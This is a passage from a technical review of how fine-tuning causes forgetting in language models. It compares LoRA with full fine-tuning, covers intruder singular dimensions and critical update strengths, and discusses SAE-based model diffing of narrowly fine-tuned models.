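In principle, a developer could take the directions fⱼ from SAE features. This would let them protect important features that rarely appear in Wikipedia, such as those involved in refusing dangerous requests. However, the protection would depend on how accurately the SAE estimates those directions, and SAEs are least reliable for rare features.

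Sparing a single feature requires only a slightly larger update if the feature's overlap with the target is incidental. If the update must not respond to a feature whose overlap with f₁ is s, its smallest possible squared norm grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s²). At the typical overlap of 0.016, that is an increase of 0.03%. A developer could therefore easily protect one chosen direction, such as a persona direction that separates a model's misaligned answers from its aligned ones, provided that the new task doesn't depend on it. At an overlap of 0.9, which would plausibly arise only through learning, the squared norm must grow more than fivefold. At an overlap of 1, as with Mayakovsky and Bukovsky in GPT-J's first layer, no update to that matrix can change one without changing the other.

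## Whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning

The first large comparison found that models fine-tuned with LoRA forget less than models fine-tuned in full. If the fifth premise, that low rank makes an update more disruptive, were correct, they should forget more.

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics. For each subject, some runs used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, and others used 70 to 100 million tokens of questions with answers. The LoRA adapters had ranks of 16, 64 and 256. They measured learning with GSM8K for mathematics and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for code. To measure forgetting, they averaged accuracy on three multiple-choice tests: HellaSwag (how an everyday event continues), WinoGrande (what an ambiguous pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (school science).

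The table compares full fine-tuning with rank-256 LoRA, except where it lists another rank. The learning and retention scores do not always come from the same checkpoint.

| Training data | New task, full | New task, LoRA | Retained accuracy, full | Retained accuracy, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Code, questions | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% (rank 64) |
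| Maths, raw text | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Maths, questions | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning on code and slightly less on mathematics. Higher ranks generally learned more and forgot more.

Biderman and colleagues call it trivial that a model that changes less also forgets less. They also tested whether LoRA forgets less for the same amount of learning, and the results were mixed. On code questions, rank-256 LoRA matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and forgot less. On mathematics questions, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

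### Comparisons at equal learning

The learning rate strongly affects how much a model forgets. Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting at the rate where each method learned best. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) instead compared results from every learning rate they tried, including checkpoints from partway through training. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on mathematics, code and general instructions. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Among the LoRA models, higher ranks generally had a better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Full fine-tuning also had a better trade-off than LoRA on Llama-2-7B.

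The two papers are compatible, because Liu, Wang and Zhang reproduced the earlier finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less when they compared the methods only at the learning rate where each learned best. A developer who chooses the learning rate by the score on the new task will therefore probably see LoRA forget less, but one who also measures forgetting may do better with full fine-tuning at a lower rate. The dispute is less settled for code, where LoRA's advantage was clearest, because the Llama experiment used only mathematics.

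Full fine-tuning did better than LoRA only when it used the same optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as pretraining. GPT-2 models pretrained with AdamW forgot more when fine-tuned with Muon, and those pretrained with Muon forgot more when fine-tuned with AdamW. So two methods can cause different amounts of forgetting even when neither restricts the rank.

To explain this, Liu, Wang and Zhang approximate forgetting by

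½ × average of ‖ΔWx‖²

where x is an activation from the pretraining data. Apart from the factor of one half, this is the quantity that ROME minimises, and rank does not enter it directly. They argue that an optimiser shapes the model's activations during pretraining and that its later updates suit that shape. Their proof needs strong simplifying assumptions, including one about activations that they themselves call slightly strong.

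Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, trained BERT on four language tasks in sequence. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with rank-8 LoRA, but the fully fine-tuned models still had higher final accuracy (64.5% against 59.5%).

These figures suggest that the LoRA models learned very little. Average forgetting covers only the first three of the four tasks, so average accuracy just after training on each task equals the final average accuracy plus three quarters of the average forgetting. That gives about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. Always giving the most common answer would also score about 60% on these four tests.

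A six-task version of the experiment supports the same conclusion. LoRA's accuracy fell by 36 to 38 points on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The correct answer is "yes" for about 68% of the test's sentence pairs, so a model that switched from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" would lose about 37 points.

The learning rate is the likely cause, because Pandey reports using the same rate for both methods and LoRA usually needs a higher one. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, with a learning rate 15 times higher for rank-8 LoRA than for full fine-tuning. The two methods reached nearly the same accuracy on most of the six tasks, and LoRA still forgot less of the pretraining data.

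The result reversed when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the six tasks in sequence, merging the adapter into the model after each task and starting a new one. LoRA and full fine-tuning performed equally well on the first task, but performance on earlier tasks then fell faster with LoRA, and fastest at the lowest ranks. This finding conflicts with Pandey's result and is better evidence about rank, because both methods had learned the first task.

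Pandey attributes LoRA's low forgetting to its frozen weights rather than its low rank. In a separate experiment, training only the final classifier produced 3.1% forgetting, close to LoRA's 2.6%, while training the top two of BERT's 12 layers produced 14.8%. This suggests that low forgetting doesn't require low rank, but a model that learns almost nothing would also forget little.

*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) compared LoRA with five other methods that train few parameters. The study used two language models and one image generator, chose each method's learning rate by its score on the new task, and repeated each run with three random seeds. LoRA forgot least in 9 of the 12 settings: four of six for mathematics, both for coding and three of four for images.

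The study did not include full fine-tuning, so it cannot settle whether LoRA forgets less, but it does help separate the effect of rank from that of other properties. PiSSA trains a low-rank term much like LoRA's but starts it from the strongest components of the original matrix. OFT multiplies each matrix by an approximate rotation, so its update can have full rank. After training on code, Llama-3.1-8B's loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.011 with LoRA, 0.025 with OFT and 0.043 with PiSSA. The increase was about four times as large with PiSSA as with LoRA, although both methods make low-rank updates. OFT did not consistently forget more than the low-rank methods, since it forgot least when the same model was trained on mathematics at the largest budget.

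The disagreements make more sense once it is clear what each comparison held equal.

| Comparison | Held equal | Main difference left | Method that forgot less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | Model and data, with the best learning rate for each method | Amount learned | LoRA |
| Liu, Wang and Zhang | Amount learned, over many learning rates | Size and shape of the update | Full fine-tuning |
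| Pandey | Model, data and learning rate | Amount learned | LoRA |
| Shuttleworth and colleagues, single tasks | Approximate accuracy on the new task | Size and shape of the update | LoRA, except at high learning rates |
| Shuttleworth and colleagues, sequence | Accuracy on the first task | Size and shape of the update | Full fine-tuning |
| Li and colleagues | Data, adapted matrices and approximate number of trained parameters | Form of the update | LoRA, among six efficient methods |

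No comparison held the norm of the update equal across ranks. By the energy identity, this control is needed to separate the effect of rank from the effect of the update's size.

### Intruder dimensions

LoRA and full fine-tuning also leave different traces in the weights. To find them, Shuttleworth and colleagues used the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

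W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Each part responds to one input direction, the singular vector vᵢ, and writes to one output direction, the singular vector uᵢ, with a strength equal to the singular value σᵢ. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions, so they cannot correspond one to one with features in superposition.

An intruder dimension is a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix that resembles no singular vector of the original. The procedure for finding intruders has four steps:

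1. Decompose the matrix before and after fine-tuning.
2. Take the k singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix with the largest singular values. The main tests used k = 10.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each of these and every original singular vector.
4. Count the vector as an intruder if its highest similarity is below a threshold ε.

In a square matrix, the original singular vectors span the whole space, so an intruder is a mixture of them rather than a direction absent from the original matrix. In 4,096 dimensions, a direction that mixes them all equally has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each.

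Fully fine-tuned models almost never had intruders among their top ten singular vectors, but LoRA models often did. In Llama-2-7B checkpoints from Biderman and colleagues, intruders appeared at ranks up to at least 256 but were absent at rank 2,048 in the model trained on mathematics. LoRA's strength constant α also had an effect. When it was fixed at 8 instead of set to twice the rank, RoBERTa had intruders at every rank tested and forgot more, with similar accuracy on the new task.

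Higher learning rates also produced more intruders. In a sweep with rank-8 LoRA on RoBERTa, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting, and at high learning rates LoRA forgot more than the full fine-tuning baseline. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation was 0.59. A higher learning rate also makes the whole update larger, so these correlations alone don't show that intruders cause forgetting.

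Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore changed the intruders directly. In each matrix they multiplied the strength of the top intruder by a factor λ, where λ = 1 leaves it unchanged and λ = 0 removes it:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

The table shows percentage changes in accuracy on the new task and in the forgetting that fine-tuning had caused, which is measured by loss on pretraining data.

| Model and task | Rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
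|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.0% | −33.2% | −1.6% | −50.6% |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 1 | −0.6% | −11.0% | −8.3% | −14.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 256 | −0.9% | −7.0% | −4.3% | −12.8% |

Shrinking the intruders restored only some of the lost performance, though often with little loss on the new task. The largest reported reduction in forgetting is 52%, and many are far smaller. The researchers changed only one intruder per matrix, so other intruders may account for some of the remaining forgetting.

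In a control experiment, shrinking pretrained singular vectors of similar strength increased forgetting. This shows that intruders differ from the components that hold the model's original knowledge, but not that they are more harmful than the rest of the update. Shrinking an intruder also moves the matrix back towards its original state, and shrinking any other part of ΔW might do the same. A better control would reduce the norm of the update by the same amount without targeting intruders.

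### The critical strength of an update

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* explains intruders with a simple example in which adding a random rank-one matrix should create an intruder if its strength exceeds the original matrix's largest singular value. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses a result from random matrix theory to calculate more precisely the strength at which an intruder appears.

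Suppose the update is θuvᵀ, where u and v are random directions of length one and θ is the strength. For a square matrix with d dimensions, their condition for a new leading singular value z simplifies to

(1/d) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²) = 1/θ

where z must be larger than every original singular value. As z grows, the left side falls. A weak update makes the right side too large to match, so no new singular value separates from the rest. The critical strength θ̄ is the smallest θ for which a solution exists.

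For example, a random matrix with 4,096 dimensions and a largest singular value of about 2 has a Frobenius norm of about 64 and a critical strength of 1. A random rank-one update therefore reaches the critical strength at only half the largest singular value and 1/64 of the Frobenius norm. An update of strength 2 creates a new singular value of 2 + 1/2 = 2.5, which becomes the largest in the matrix.

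Real weight matrices have more uneven singular values, so Xie and Alanwar compute θ̄ separately for each matrix. The sum becomes infinite at the largest original singular value, so they must evaluate it slightly above that value. Across the evaluation points they tested, θ̄ typically varied by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in ordinary language models.

For a trained LoRA adapter, they ask how far someone could scale the update before an intruder appears. The predicted scale is

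s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

where γ = α/r and σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA. The trained adapter corresponds to a scale of 1. If s* is below 1, the adapter should already have created an intruder. If s* is 3, the update could become three times as strong first.

The researchers tested the formula on 18 adapters for seven models, including a mixture-of-experts model and one without attention. For each of 9,840 adapted matrices, they scaled the update up and down and recorded the scale at which an intruder first appeared. The formula predicted this scale to within a factor of two for 82% of the matrices.

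That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because assigning every matrix in an adapter the median threshold measured for that adapter reaches 83%. Unlike the formula, this method requires measuring the thresholds first, and it doesn't distinguish between matrices in the same adapter. The formula's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with the measured thresholds, and they separated matrices with intruders from those without with an AUC of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Intruders usually appeared at a lower strength than predicted, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

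With rank-256 adapters trained on mathematics, 91% of the adapted matrices in Mistral-7B had intruders, but none did in OLMo-2-7B. When the researchers doubled the strength of Mistral's adapter, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the text, rose from 9.7 to 9,092. Across 16 adapters, the strength at which perplexity began to rise sharply had a correlation of 0.86 with the median threshold.

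Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, found a similar effect in a simplified mathematical model of attention. Their analysis suggests that forgetting rises abruptly from little to substantial as the norm of the update grows, and also as the network gets deeper. They study how token representations move, whereas Xie and Alanwar study the singular values of the weights.

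To separate the effect of an update's size from the effect of crossing the threshold, Xie and Alanwar divided an adapter's matrices into those predicted to be above their thresholds and those predicted to be below. They applied the update to one group at a time, scaled to the same total norm. In Mistral at twice the normal strength, updating the matrices above the threshold raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while updating the others raised it to only 39. This 240-fold difference comes from a model that had already collapsed. In Qwen and Llama, the increases differed by a factor of only about 1.5.

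The test shows that updates with equal norms can cause very unequal damage. It does not fully isolate intruders as the cause, because the two groups contain different matrices, and some may affect the model more whether or not they have intruders. But matching the norms also pushed some matrices in the weaker group past their own thresholds, which would make the measured difference too small.

A developer can often avoid the problem without changing the rank. Limiting the strength of Mistral's adapter according to the thresholds reduced the increase in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.77 without hurting performance on the new task. Using one lower strength for every matrix worked about as well. Retraining at half the learning rate worked better still, raising perplexity by only 1.12 and reducing the share of matrices with intruders from 91% to 27%. This supports Liu, Wang and Zhang's emphasis on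 the learning rate.

### Concentrated and spread-out updates

The threshold applies to an update's strength along its strongest direction, and low rank can raise that strength without increasing the norm. The table shows an update of norm 2 to the random matrix above, divided equally among several perpendicular directions.

| Number of directions | Strength of each | Compared with the critical strength |
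|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | Twice as strong |
| 4 | 1.00 | Equal |
| 16 | 0.50 | Half as strong |
| 385 | 0.10 | A tenth as strong |

In a tight frame, the energy identity makes the total squared disturbance of all features the same in every row. Only the concentrated update makes one direction stand out from the rest of the matrix.

Concentrating a disturbance on a few features can then matter because later layers filter out small disturbances. In the earlier example with 100 active features, a later feature's reading contains interference of about 0.15, and a reading above 0.5 triggers a false activation. Suppose an update adds a random disturbance with a typical size of 0.3 along one such feature. That feature becomes falsely active on about one input in 15, which adds 0.068 false activations per input. If the update instead spreads the same total squared disturbance evenly over 100 features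 with perpendicular directions, each receives only 0.03, and the update adds about 0.012 false activations per input in total.

Spreading the disturbance helps only if each feature's share is small enough for the threshold to remove. With a disturbance ten times as large, the concentrated update makes one feature falsely active on about 43% of inputs. Spreading that disturbance gives each of the 100 features a disturbance of 0.3, which adds almost seven false activations per input. In this example, low rank is therefore more harmful for moderate updates and less harmful for very large ones.

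According to Xie and Alanwar, full fine-tuning creates almost no intruders because it spreads a comparable amount of change over more directions than LoRA does. In their fully fine-tuned models, the updates spread over roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama. Outside the leading directions of the original matrices, the strongest part of the update was typically at 0.5% of the critical strength in Qwen and 0.8% in Llama.

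But spreading alone cannot explain such a large gap. A LoRA update that reaches the critical strength has a norm of at least θ̄. If full fine-tuning spread the same norm over 385 directions, its strongest direction would have at least 1/√385, or about 5%, of the critical strength. The reported figure is 0.5%, a tenth of that. Unless most of the change lay within the leading original directions, these full updates must also have been much smaller than a LoRA update that crosses the threshold. A smaller norm would reduce forgetting at any rank.

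A more controlled experiment tested synthetic updates of equal norm on about 24 matrices from Qwen. Updates concentrated in one random direction created intruders in every matrix, at the predicted strength. Spreading the updates over 16 random directions tripled the strength needed to create intruders. A concentrated update aligned with the strongest original directions created none at any strength. The experiment did not measure forgetting, which could occur without intruders if an update changes a direction that the model already uses heavily.

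Such changes may do considerable harm. Li and colleagues restored the original singular vectors in one part of each matrix at a time. For all six methods, restoring the strongest components reduced forgetting more than restoring the middle or the weakest ones. For LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the strongest components removed about half of the increase in loss on general text, but lowered accuracy on mathematics by 27 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell by only one point. Whether an update can avoid changing the most sensitive directions evidently depends on the model and the task.

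### Whether extra rank causes more forgetting

The case for low rank is strongest when the new task needs only a small change. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but worse at mathematics, science and programming. LoRA made them about as safe and largely preserved their reasoning, although some scores fell slightly. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a rank of one gave the best or nearly the best balance between safety and reasoning.

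To explain this, they analyse a linear regression model that has learned a base task and then learns a second one. LoRA needs enough rank to represent the second task, and any rank beyond that damages the base task. The damage grows roughly as

(LoRA rank − rank the new task needs) / intrinsic dimension of the base task

The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions that the base task uses. If a refusal task needs rank one, a rank-8 adapter has an excess rank of seven. The ratio of excess rank to intrinsic dimension is 0.007 if the base task uses 1,000 dimensions and 0.7 if it uses ten. The theory predicts that low rank protects complex abilities best when the new task is simple. As predicted, LoRA lost its advantage when the ability being preserved was ordinary instruction-following, which the paper treats as lower-dimensional than reasoning.

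This is the opposite of the fifth premise, because the harm comes from too many directions. It also seems to conflict with Liu, Wang and Zhang, who found better trade-offs at higher ranks. The tasks may explain the difference. Refusing a request may need only one new direction, whereas learning mathematics or code may need many, and forcing them into a few could require a larger or more concentrated update. No experiment in a real model has varied the rank a task needs while holding the norm of the update constant.

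Even the claim that full fine-tuning makes high-rank changes depends on the measure. Xue and Mirzasoleiman use the stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value:

stable rank = ‖ΔW‖²_F / σ₁²

A matrix with r equal singular values has a stable rank of r, but its stable rank can be close to 1 if one singular value is much larger than the rest. The paper describes its full fine-tuning updates, which have stable ranks of about 40 to 100 in most layers, as relatively high-rank.

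*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) argues that such numbers mean little without the value for a random matrix of the same shape. The stable rank of a square random matrix is about a quarter of its dimension, or about 1,280 at the 14-billion-parameter model's width of 5,120. Updates with stable ranks of 40 to 100 are therefore highly concentrated compared with noise, although their stable ranks are far higher than that of a rank-one adapter, which is 1.

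The update in a fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. Altaf found that the strongest direction held 4.2% of the squared norm, compared with 0.6% for noise, and that the stable rank was 4.5 times lower than for noise. But the update looks almost random when measured by how many singular values are at least 1% of the largest. On average, 97% met that threshold, compared with 99.6% for noise.

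This also qualifies the finding by Biderman and colleagues that full updates have ranks 10 to 100 times those of typical LoRA adapters. They measured rank as the number of directions needed to hold 90% of the squared norm, which can depend heavily on the many weak directions. Two updates could therefore have similar strong directions but very different ranks.

Altaf also shows that spread-out updates can do damage. Adding a random matrix with the same norm as a real fine-tuning update reduced one model's accuracy on GSM8K from 60% to 5%. Random noise has no dominant direction, so this damage is hard to attribute to concentration. A trained update of the same norm can leave the model working because training chooses its directions, which counts against the third premise. Neither the rank nor the number of intruders is enough to predict how much a model will forget.

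### What a benchmark score can hide

As with GLUE, a model's HellaSwag score can stay steady even if its responses to other features change. The test does not detect disturbances that are too small to change the preferred answer, or disturbances to features that its questions never activate.

Loss on general text is more sensitive, but it gives little weight to rare features. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 100,000, and disturbing it raises the loss on those tokens by 5, which makes the correct token about 150 times less likely. The average loss would rise by only 0.00005. Li and colleagues measured the increase in loss for Qwen after LoRA training on code, and it varied by about 0.0005 between random seeds. This variation is ten times as large as the effect of severely damaging the feature, so the damage would be undetectable.

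A large fall in a score is also hard to interpret, because it might come from small disturbances to many unrelated features, a large change to a few common ones, or the model overusing answers from the training data, as may have happened in the AEGIS experiments. None of the comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning measured which features changed, so these tests can't distinguish forgetting caused by incidental overlap from forgetting caused by learned overlap.

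## Which features change when real models are fine-tuned

Several researchers have looked for disturbed features by comparing models' activations before and after fine-tuning, which is called model diffing. If incidental overlap causes the side effects, fine-tuning should slightly change thousands of unrelated features. If fine-tuning works mainly through features related to the task, the changes should be fewer, larger and easier to interpret.

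### Comparing features before and after training

The usual method runs the same text through both models and records the activations h (original) and h′ (fine-tuned) at the same layer and token. An SAE fitted to the original model converts each activation into feature strengths. For feature i the strength is

zᵢ(h) = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

where eᵢ is the direction along which the SAE reads the feature and bᵢ is an offset. Fine-tuning has changed the feature's strength by zᵢ(h′) − zᵢ(h). The SAE is frozen and the text is the same, so the difference must come from the model.

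The main risk is that the SAE no longer describes the fine-tuned model. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) fitted SAEs to six base models and applied them to the chat versions. The share of variance that the SAEs failed to explain rose by about five percentage points when the text changed from web pages to chats, but by only two or three more when the model changed as well. In *SAE-FD* (2026), eight successive rounds of LoRA training lowered the share of variance explained by 4.4 points, to 90.3%. Transfer does fail in some cases. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports failures on one early Gemma model and on tokens with unusually large activations, such as the marker that begins a text. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found that transfer broke down at the deepest layer of a diffusion language model.

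An SAE can reconstruct an activation well and still miss the change caused by fine-tuning. If h and h′ have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.996, a typical value for an early layer, the squared length of their difference is 2(1 − 0.996), or 0.8%, of the activation's squared length. An SAE that leaves 10% of the variance unexplained could miss such a change entirely. The SAE also represents every change in terms of the original features, so it cannot reveal a new feature.

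Fitting a crosscoder to both models avoids the second problem, but *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out that crosscoders can overlook what narrow training adds. A crosscoder can use only a few features per activation, and nearly all of these are common features that both models share. Rare features are also hard to track with SAEs. After reinforcement learning in *SAEPO* (2026), 94% to 97% of a model's 1,000 most frequently active SAE features were still among the top 1,000, but this figure does not cover features outside that group.

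### One dominant component and some unrelated features

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) applied the method to four fully fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B, each trained on one task: mathematics, logical inference, refusing harmful requests or calling software tools. The activations barely rotated, with cosine similarities of at least 0.96 at all three layers examined. The SAE feature strengths changed much more. After training on logical inference, their cosine similarity fell to 0.56 at layer 22 of 26.

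Some of that gap may come from the SAE itself. Its 262,144 features share 1,152 dimensions, so a slight rotation of the activations could switch off one feature and switch on a near-duplicate. Adding random vectors of the same length to the original activations would show how much divergence to expect from any change of that size, but Chopra did not run this control.

To find the main directions of change, Chopra put the differences h′ − h into a matrix with one row per token, subtracted the average row, and computed the singular value decomposition. At layer 7, the largest component accounted for 79% of the variance for inference, 75% for tool calls and 68% for mathematics. At layer 22, it accounted for 33%, 18% and 17%. Fine-tuning could change every weight in these models, so a change in activations can be concentrated without a low-rank update.

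The early-layer figures could be an artifact of the token that begins each text. This token often has an enormous activation, which is the same in every text because nothing precedes it. If fine-tuning changes that activation even slightly, the repeated change could dominate the variance and appear as a single component. Chopra does not describe excluding such tokens.

Chopra then pushed the original model's activations along each component by one standard deviation and counted the SAE features that switched on or off. For components that caused unusually many switches, a language model sorted the ten most frequently switched features into seven categories, using short descriptions of each. Six categories covered the functions of an assistant, such as reasoning, code and safety. The seventh, "collateral", was for "hyper-specific or functionally unrelated features", such as trivia or particular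 people and places.

| Training task | Collateral features at layer 7 | Collateral features at layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 of 10 | 3 of 20 |
| Logical inference | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Tool calls | 4 of 10 | 6 of 50 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 6 of 30 | 1 of 10 |

The classifier labeled 30 of the 150 listed features "collateral". Chopra concludes that fine-tuning is not fully surgical, but the counts are weak evidence of disturbance. The classifier was instructed to use that label for any feature unrelated to an assistant's abilities, whether or not the feature was related to the training task. A feature for a particular place might be useful in a word problem and still count as collateral. Conversely, four of the ten features listed at layer 22 after inference training concerned code, which seems unrelated to that task, but they did not count as collateral.

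There is also no base rate for comparison. Most features in so large a dictionary may be highly specific, so 20% could be lower than the share among randomly chosen features. The totals also depend on the procedure, which lists ten features for each selected component. Chopra infers that safety training acts unusually early in the network because it switched 30 features at layer 7 and ten at layer 22, but these counts only mean that the procedure selected three components at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

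The study also does not show that the changes affect behaviour. The features switched when Chopra shifted the original model's activations, so they may not have switched in the fine-tuned model. Chopra did not test whether restoring them changed any answers.

### Whether changed features predict side effects

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected features to behaviour in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems and found that 100 of the SAE's 28,672 features accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most-changed features to zero quickly damaged the model's mathematical ability, while zeroing random features had little effect. The other 75% was spread over more than 28,000 features, so it could include many small disturbances.

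The researchers then tried to predict in which other subjects performance would drop, using only the original model. They showed it two worked solutions from the training data and recorded which features changed most. Of the top 100, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. The researchers then scored each subject in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, by how strongly worked examples from that subject affected the predicted features. Across three models, these scores correlated above 0.7 with the size of the change in performance.

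For Qwen, performance fell by 9.8% in engineering, 6.4% in chemistry and 0.2% in law. This pattern fits learned overlap, since engineering questions probably use many of the same features as mathematics. Scattered interference should affect law about as much as engineering. However, the correlations used only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which tends to inflate them. Questions that need long calculations may also be more fragile, so any damage would hurt engineering more than law.

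### Whether adapters write in new directions

Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mainly affects when existing features activate, which they call feature drift. Their main example is refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They picked the 64 SAE features that most strongly distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the chat model, and combined them to approximate a known refusal direction. The combined direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the known one, but removing it from the chat model's activations still cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Only five of the 64 features were also among the top 64 in the base model. The chat model therefore seems to use existing directions for a new purpose, although the researchers had to build their approximation from existing directions.

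Prasanth K reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the LoRA adapters for Gemma-2-9B described earlier, arguing that they use a geometrically distinct set of features, which tools built for the original model could miss. Prasanth K trained 24 new SAEs on the difference h′ − h, one for each combination of four ranks and six layers, and compared their features with those of SAEs fitted to the original model. On average, a new feature's closest match among the 16,384 original features had a cosine similarity of only 0.071. The new SAEs also reconstructed the differences with 46% to 86% less error than the original SAEs.

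The similarity of 0.071 is close to what random directions would give. Prasanth K compares it with an expected value of zero, which is correct for one random pair but not for the best of 16,384 matches. In 3,584 dimensions, the best match for a random direction has an average cosine similarity of about 0.067. The paper also measured the average angle between the main 256-dimensional subspaces of the two sets of features, which was about 74 degrees, compared with about 77 for random subspaces.

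The adapters may have written in directions unrelated to the original features. But an SAE's features start as random directions, and those that rarely activate during training stay close to where they started. If most of the 16,384 new features rarely activated, the average similarity would be at chance whatever the adapter did. Prasanth K also acknowledges that the study lacks a baseline comparison between two SAEs fitted to the original model's activations.

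The reconstruction test has a different problem. It gives difference vectors to the original SAEs, which are designed for whole activations and add a fixed offset to every reconstruction. When the difference is small, the offset alone could make the error larger than the input. This would explain why the errors were worst at layer 5, where the differences were smallest. A fairer test would pass h and h′ through the original SAE separately and subtract the results.

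Even a truly new direction would affect the original features. If they form a tight frame, the squared overlaps between any unit-length direction and the features sum to about 4.6. An adapter that reuses a feature should overlap strongly with it, while one that disturbs features incidentally should overlap slightly with many. Low similarity to every original feature would therefore be evidence against reuse, but not against disturbance.

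### A constant shift on every input

The clearest change in narrowly trained models fits neither description well. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, others to give harmful advice, and a few to play a word-guessing game. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference h′ − h at each of the first five tokens.

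This average revealed the training topic even though the text was unrelated to it. In a model trained on risky financial advice, the words most closely associated with the average difference included "stocks" and "investments". Adding a scaled-up version of the difference to the model's activations made the model answer a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a pitch for high-growth stocks. An AI agent that received this information and could ask the models five questions identified the broad topic or purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the information succeeded in 39% of cases with 50 questions.

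Scattered interference would not leave such a trace, because interference with random signs averages out. A typical leak of 0.15 on one input would shrink to about 0.0015 when averaged over 10,000 independent inputs, while a constant shift would keep its full size. Chopra's analysis could not detect a constant shift, because it subtracted the average before looking for components.

LoRA can produce a constant shift even though it adds no constant term. If ordinary activations have an average h̄, the output of the update splits into two parts:

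ΔWh = ΔWh̄ + ΔW(h − h̄)

The first part is the same for every input, and a rank-one update is enough to produce it. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that LoRA often works essentially this way when a fine-tuned model generalises surprisingly far from its training data. Training a single constant vector instead of an adapter produced the same kind of generalisation.

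A constant shift affects related features much more than unrelated ones. In the running example with 100 active features, an activation has a length of about 10. If fine-tuning adds a shift of length 2, a feature whose direction has an overlap of 0.3 with the shift gains 0.6 on every input. That is enough to exceed the threshold of 0.5 on about three quarters of the inputs where the feature should be inactive. An unrelated feature typically gains or loses only 0.03. Across all 65,536 features, the number of false activations per input rises from about 31 to 39. Overlaps as large as 0.3 are more likely to be learned than incidental, so the shift mainly activates features related to its meaning.

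The shift could still be accidental if the update's input direction happened to overlap with h̄. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the activation along the shift with the corresponding part from the original model. In all three models, the loss on the fine-tuning data rose, so the shift was helping with the trained task. In two of them, the loss on ordinary text fell. The result for the third, a Gemma model, was inconclusive because replacing other parts of its activations also hurt performance.

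They describe the shift as a form of overfitting. Every training document concerns the same topic, so the model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time, and no example in the data penalizes this. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training documents substantially weakened the trace. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above the minimum grade for identifying the topic. Adding ordinary text also made some models, especially a small Llama model, learn the false facts less well. Chat training that covered many topics left little or no trace.

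This is evidence for the third premise, that training does not avoid side effects, but only when the training data are narrow. The shift mostly disappears when the data are more varied, so crowded geometry alone cannot explain it.

### Gains and losses on unrelated tasks

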